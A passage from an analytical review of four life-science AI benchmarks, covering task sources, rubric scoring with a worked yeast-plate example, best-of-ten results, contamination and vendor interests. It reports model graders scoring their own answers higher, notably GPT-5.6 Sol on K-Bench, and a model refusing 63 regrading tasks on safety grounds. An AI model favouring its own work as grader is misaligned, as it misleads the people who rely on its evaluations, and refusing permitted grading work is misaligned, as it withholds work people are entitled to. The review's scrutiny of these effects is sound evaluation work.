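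Benchling followed it in October with *BenchBench-Cloning*, which has 65 tasks. Fifty come from laboratory notebooks on Benchling, and in these a scientist asks for a particular plasmid (a ring of DNA). The model gets an inventory of up to eight starting plasmids and writes a plan in a formal language with 42 operations. As in LABBench2's CloningQA, a program simulates the plan, which passes only if it ends with a single product with the right sequence. The other 15 come from published studies, and the model has to work out which constructs an experiment needs.

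*K-Bench* comes from K-Dense, which runs an online research agent. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 200 user sessions at random, gave the first message of each to nine models, and kept the 178 requests that all nine completed. Only 59 of these requests concern the life sciences, and the models work entirely on a computer, so K-Bench measures general research assistance more than laboratory skill.

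| | LifeSciBench | BenchBench-Protocol | BenchBench-Cloning | K-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Scientists hired to write them | Private edits to published protocols | Private notebooks (50), published studies (15) | Real requests to a research agent |
| Public material | Sample tasks | Sample tasks | The 15 design tasks, with solutions | The rubric, with scores to follow |
| Web access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
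| Grading | A rubric for each task | A weighted rubric for each task | Simulator and other programs, plus a model grader on ten tasks | Three model graders with one rubric for all tasks |
| Best result | GPT-Rosalind passes 36.1% of tasks | Claude Opus 5 earns 59.2% of points | GPT-6 Astra passes 30.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol averages 8.04 out of 10 |
| Other models | 13.0–25.7% | 34.1–47.1% | 8.6–22.2% | 7.62 and below |

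The best results are on different scales. GPT-Rosalind earned 57.6% of the points on LifeSciBench, close to Opus 5's share on BenchBench-Protocol, but passing a LifeSciBench task requires at least 70% of its points. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind usually earned at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time. The five systems tested on LifeSciBench are older than those tested on the other three benchmarks, so the headroom on LifeSciBench today is probably smaller than the published figures suggest.

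### What a private edit keeps secret

Remembering the published protocol is little help on BenchBench-Protocol, because every question includes it.

Suppose a published protocol describes how to grow baker's yeast overnight in a flask. A scientist wants to grow it in a plastic plate with 96 small wells instead, so that a machine can measure how cloudy each well is every 15 minutes. The model is given the flask protocol and her request. Her own plate protocol, which includes shaking and a way to stop the wells drying out, is stored only in her Benchling account.

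The answer could still reach a model in several ways. The scientist may later publish her version in a paper's methods section. Many such changes are also common knowledge. The plate reader's manual, for example, probably recommends shaking. A model with web access can look that up, as a colleague would, but its score then depends partly on how well it searches.

Using a model as the grader can also leak a benchmark's answers, because the grader needs the answer key as well as the question. Benchling sent its rubrics to GPT-5.6 Terra, the OpenAI model that graded the answers, and sent 20 of them to Claude Opus 5 for a second opinion. The benchmark also tests both of these models, so their developers have received answer keys to it. Benchling could avoid this by running an open-weight grader on its own computers.

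K-Dense sent its users' requests to outside companies through services set up not to retain them. It does not plan to release the requests, so nobody else can run a new model on K-Bench.

The 15 design tasks in BenchBench-Cloning are the most exposed to contamination, because Benchling has published their solutions. Astra passed 42.7% of its attempts on them and 27.0% on the 50 private tasks. If the gap is much wider for later models, leakage will be one possible explanation.

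### A rubric score worked by hand

BenchBench-Protocol's grader gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2, where 1 is partial credit. Each criterion also has a weight. The score is

Σ(weight × grade) / Σ(weight × 2)

In the yeast case, suppose the scientist's edits produced the five criteria below, and a model answering her question advised her to shake the plate, watch for evaporation, include some wells without yeast, and check a few readings against the flask. It also suggested keeping the whole plate in a humid box.

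| Criterion | Weight | Grade | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake the plate between readings so the cells don't settle | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Seal the plate with a film that lets air through | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Fill the outer wells with water, because they dry out first | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Include wells with broth but no yeast, for comparison | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Measure the same culture in the flask and the plate to relate the two readings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
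| **Total** | | | **12** | **20** |

The score is 12/20, or 60%. The humid box might protect the outer wells as well as water would, and a grader who accepted it as equivalent would give 2 on the third criterion, raising the score to 80%. A grader who was more generous only about evaporation would give 2 on the second criterion, for a total of 75%. Either decision would turn a fail into a pass, since LifeSciBench's pass mark is 70%.

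### The best of ten attempts

A language model's answers to the same question vary, so Sivakumar and colleagues ran each model ten times on every task. They report the average score and the expected best score among *k* attempts. They calculate the expected best score by repeatedly drawing *k* of the ten scores, keeping the highest from each draw and averaging the results.

Suppose a model's ten answers to the yeast question score 40% five times, 60% four times and 80% once, for an average of 52%. If the scientist reads two of the ten at random, the better one will score about 60% on average. If she reads all ten, the best will score 80%.

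| BenchBench-Protocol | One attempt | Best of ten | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% | 31% |

Opus 5 misses about 41 points with one attempt. Sixteen of those are for things it can do but not reliably, and it still misses about 25 with ten attempts. Kimi K3 and Sol score about the same with one attempt, but Kimi's answers vary more, so its best answers score higher.

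The best-of-ten figure probably overstates ability, because the highest score partly reflects lucky grading. If ten answers were equally good and random grading errors typically moved each score by 5 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points above the average. A scientist would also have to recognise the best of ten plausible answers without the rubric, which a novice may be unable to do.

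Repeated attempts are more useful in cloning, because a laboratory that knows which sequence it wants can simulate ten plans and keep one that works. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Astra solved 36 of the 50 notebook tasks at least once in ten attempts, at about two dollars per attempt. If every attempt at every task had the same 27% chance of success, it would have solved about 48, so some tasks are much harder for it than others, though it solved only two on every attempt.

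### Graders that are also contestants

Except for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, every model grader in the BenchBench-Protocol and K-Bench results was also being tested. This is a risk because a model may prefer answers written in its own style, even when the researchers hide who wrote them.

K-Bench gives the clearest evidence of models favoring themselves as graders. Its graders were GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-max. For each grader that also competed, Brueckner and colleagues calculated how much higher it scored itself than the rest of the field, then subtracted the same difference in the other graders' scores. The excess was 0.11 points out of 10 for Grok 4.5 and 0.83 for Sol. Sol's excess was about twice its overall lead over Opus 5. Without Sol's grades, Opus 5 would be first with about 8.2 and Sol second with 8.1.

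The three graders nevertheless ranked the nine models in nearly the same order. They differed in how high they scored them, especially on scientific accuracy. The rubric defines 8 as work that a specialist would accept with minor edits. Two of the graders scored two models above 8, while Sol scored none that high.

Sivakumar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Opus 5 regraded 20 tasks. The two graders gave the same grade on 81.2% of the criteria and almost never differed by more than one level. Opus 5 graded more leniently, raising its own score by 10.6 points, from 55.0% to 65.6%, and the other eight models' scores by about 5 points on average. Self-preference may explain some of the larger increase in its own score, but a lenient grader could also raise strong answers more because they contain more near misses.

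The paper's main text describes the differences between the two graders as not significant, but in its appendix the confidence interval for every model's increase excludes zero. The order of the models barely changed, and Opus 5 led under both graders. A BenchBench-Protocol score is hard to interpret without knowing which grader was used, because switching graders could raise or lower a model's score by several points without any change in its ability.

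In BenchBench-Cloning, a model grader, Astra, affects the scores of only ten design tasks. Among submissions that had already passed the program's checks, Astra failed 2 of its own 28 submissions and 32 of the 114 from other systems. Its plans may have been better, or its grading may have been biased towards them. If it had failed its own submissions at the same rate as the others, its overall score would still have been the highest, at about 29% instead of 30.6%.

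Claude Mythos 5.1 was asked to regrade 450 design submissions from six systems. It refused to grade 63 on safety grounds and agreed with the reported result in 89.7% of those it graded.

### How well model graders match experts

Two models can agree and both be wrong, so the important comparison is with specialists. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, tested five ways of setting up a model grader on four collections of answers that experts had already graded, two of them in biology. Giving the grader a single complete rubric worked best, reducing the average gap from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with the baseline graders. Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods.

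In LifeSciBench and BenchBench-Protocol, the grader judges each criterion separately, which resembles the method that did badly in RAND's tests. RAND's result may not apply to these benchmarks, because their rubrics were lists of separate points from the start. Dev and colleagues also found that itemised grading may help when the list of criteria is long.

In several cases the single-rubric grader was as accurate as people without specialist training, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Matching non-specialists is a low standard for laboratory biology, because they might not know whether a humid box can adequately replace water in the outer wells. Dev and colleagues encourage benchmark makers to check a grader against specialists before using it.

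An earlier RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), is closer to laboratory work. The researchers had models write instructions for common laboratory techniques and graded the instructions automatically. In preliminary tests the grader did as well as human experts, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous study before drawing a firm conclusion. They also found it hard to write rubrics that handle the order of steps properly.

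The four benchmarks provide little further evidence. Liu, Ho and colleagues had experts score a sample of LifeSciBench answers but do not report how closely the experts agreed with the grader. Benchling compared one model with another, and no human scored any K-Bench run.

### One scientist's choice

An edit to a protocol records how one scientist solved a problem with the equipment and reagents she had. Another scientist might have solved it differently, as with the humid box. Sivakumar and colleagues had at least two PhD scientists review every BenchBench-Protocol task, and kept only those rated highly for scientific soundness and rubric accuracy. This should remove wrong criteria, but is less likely to remove a correct criterion that excludes other correct answers, because a reviewer who reads "fill the outer wells with water" will probably agree that it is good advice.

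LifeSciBench is stricter, requiring at least 90% of the experts consulted to agree where a task has no verifiable answer. But experts can agree with a point more easily than they can think of it themselves. A rubric averages 25 points, and a specialist who answered the yeast question in three good sentences might leave out half of what a reviewer would approve.

Specialists would have to take the tests to show how much this matters, and none of the four benchmarks reports a human score. Sivakumar and colleagues rely on the reviewers' judgement that the tasks are answerable. As with LABBench2, nobody yet knows whether the best models are above or below expert level.

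A simulator avoids most of this trouble because it accepts any route to the right DNA sequence. The design tasks in *BenchBench-Cloning* are less flexible. The prompt for one task specifies the smallest set of constructs that would answer a question. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed eight constructs every time and failed, while most of the other systems passed with four. Given that instruction, the failures were fair, but they show difficulty following it more than ignorance of cloning.

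### Hard tasks and faulty rubrics

Sivakumar and colleagues selected difficult tasks, and warn that the scores may not reflect performance on the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work. Selecting for difficulty also leaves more room for scores to improve, because a test made only of problems that are hard for current models will produce low scores even if those models handle nine out of ten requests overall.

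Selecting tasks that a strong model fails can also increase the share of faulty tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks have rubrics that no sound answer could satisfy, and the model fails those 50 plus 20% of the other 950, or 190 tasks. A benchmark made from these 240 failures would have faulty rubrics in 21% of its tasks, up from 5%, and the highest possible score would fall from 95% to 79%. Sivakumar and colleagues do not describe how they judged difficulty, and their expert review would have caught some faulty tasks, so the real effect is probably smaller.

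K-Bench's random sample better reflects everyday requests. A majority of graders judged 75% of Opus 5's runs and 71% of GPT-5.6 Sol's fully successful. No model achieved this on 22 of the 178 tasks (12.4%). However, the sample excludes requests that any of the nine models refused, which may have included some ordinary biology questions.

### What the makers have to gain

OpenAI's life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, came first on OpenAI's own benchmark, and Liu, Ho and colleagues advise readers to keep that in mind. The model may have led because OpenAI developed it for this kind of work. OpenAI reports working with industry experts to test one version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, on wet-lab protocol assistance and applied research. When a company chooses both what a model should be good at and what the test contains, the model can closely fit the test without any leakage.

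*Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the Claude product integrates directly with Benchling's software. The results show no obvious favouritism, because Claude came first in BenchBench-Protocol with an OpenAI model as grader, and OpenAI's models took the top two places in BenchBench-Cloning. Benchling may gain more from the idea that laboratory records make good tests, since it holds so many of them.

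Buntz also cites Anthropic's press release, which says Claude scored 83% on LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA in October 2025, above the expert baseline. Grok 4.1 matched the experts a month later, so models took 15 months to reach expert level on that test rather than 16.

K-Dense sells a research agent with its own databases and scientific tools, and it tested the nine models without those databases and tools. The company benefits commercially from a finding that plain models often fall short. Brueckner and colleagues, all K-Dense employees, disclose this interest, but outsiders can't examine the requests to check whether the grading was fair.

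### Missing ability or a low ceiling

The best model's score of 36% on LifeSciBench could reflect a lack of ability, or faulty rubrics and strict graders that make full marks impossible. Of the 750 tasks, 579 (77%) were passed at least once by at least one of the five models. If the grader was right about those passes, the attainable maximum is at least 77%, and the best model had at least 41 points of room to improve. Nobody knows how many of the other 171 tasks (22.8%) are passable.

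On LifeSciBench, models did badly when they had to produce an exact DNA sequence or chemical structure. GPT-Rosalind met 46.9% of the rubric criteria for these outputs, and Grok 4.3 met 18.0%. Whether a DNA sequence is correct depends little on taste, so these failures probably show that the models lack the ability.

On BenchBench-Protocol, models did worse when they had to judge what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach. The models may lack that judgement, or the rubric may reflect one expert's preference. Five or six scientists could help settle this by answering a sample of those tasks under the same conditions, with the same grader. If the scientists averaged 65%, Opus 5 would be close to their level, and the rubrics would account for much of the gap between its score and full marks. If they averaged 90%, Opus 5 would be well below them.

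Benchling has a reference plan that makes the product for each of the 50 notebook tasks in BenchBench-Cloning, so a faultless model should be able to pass nearly all of them. The simulator may still be too strict. Of Astra's 365 failed attempts, 246 stopped at a primer problem, and some of those primers might have worked well enough in the lab.

The programs that check the design tasks rejected some sound work. When Benchling's team reviewed disputed submissions by hand, they reversed 22 failures, which make up about one in eight of the 171 passes at the highest effort setting. Other failures were clearly the models' mistakes. On one task, 38 of the 39 submissions had the same four constructs right, but none included the fifth, a control needed to rule out another explanation.
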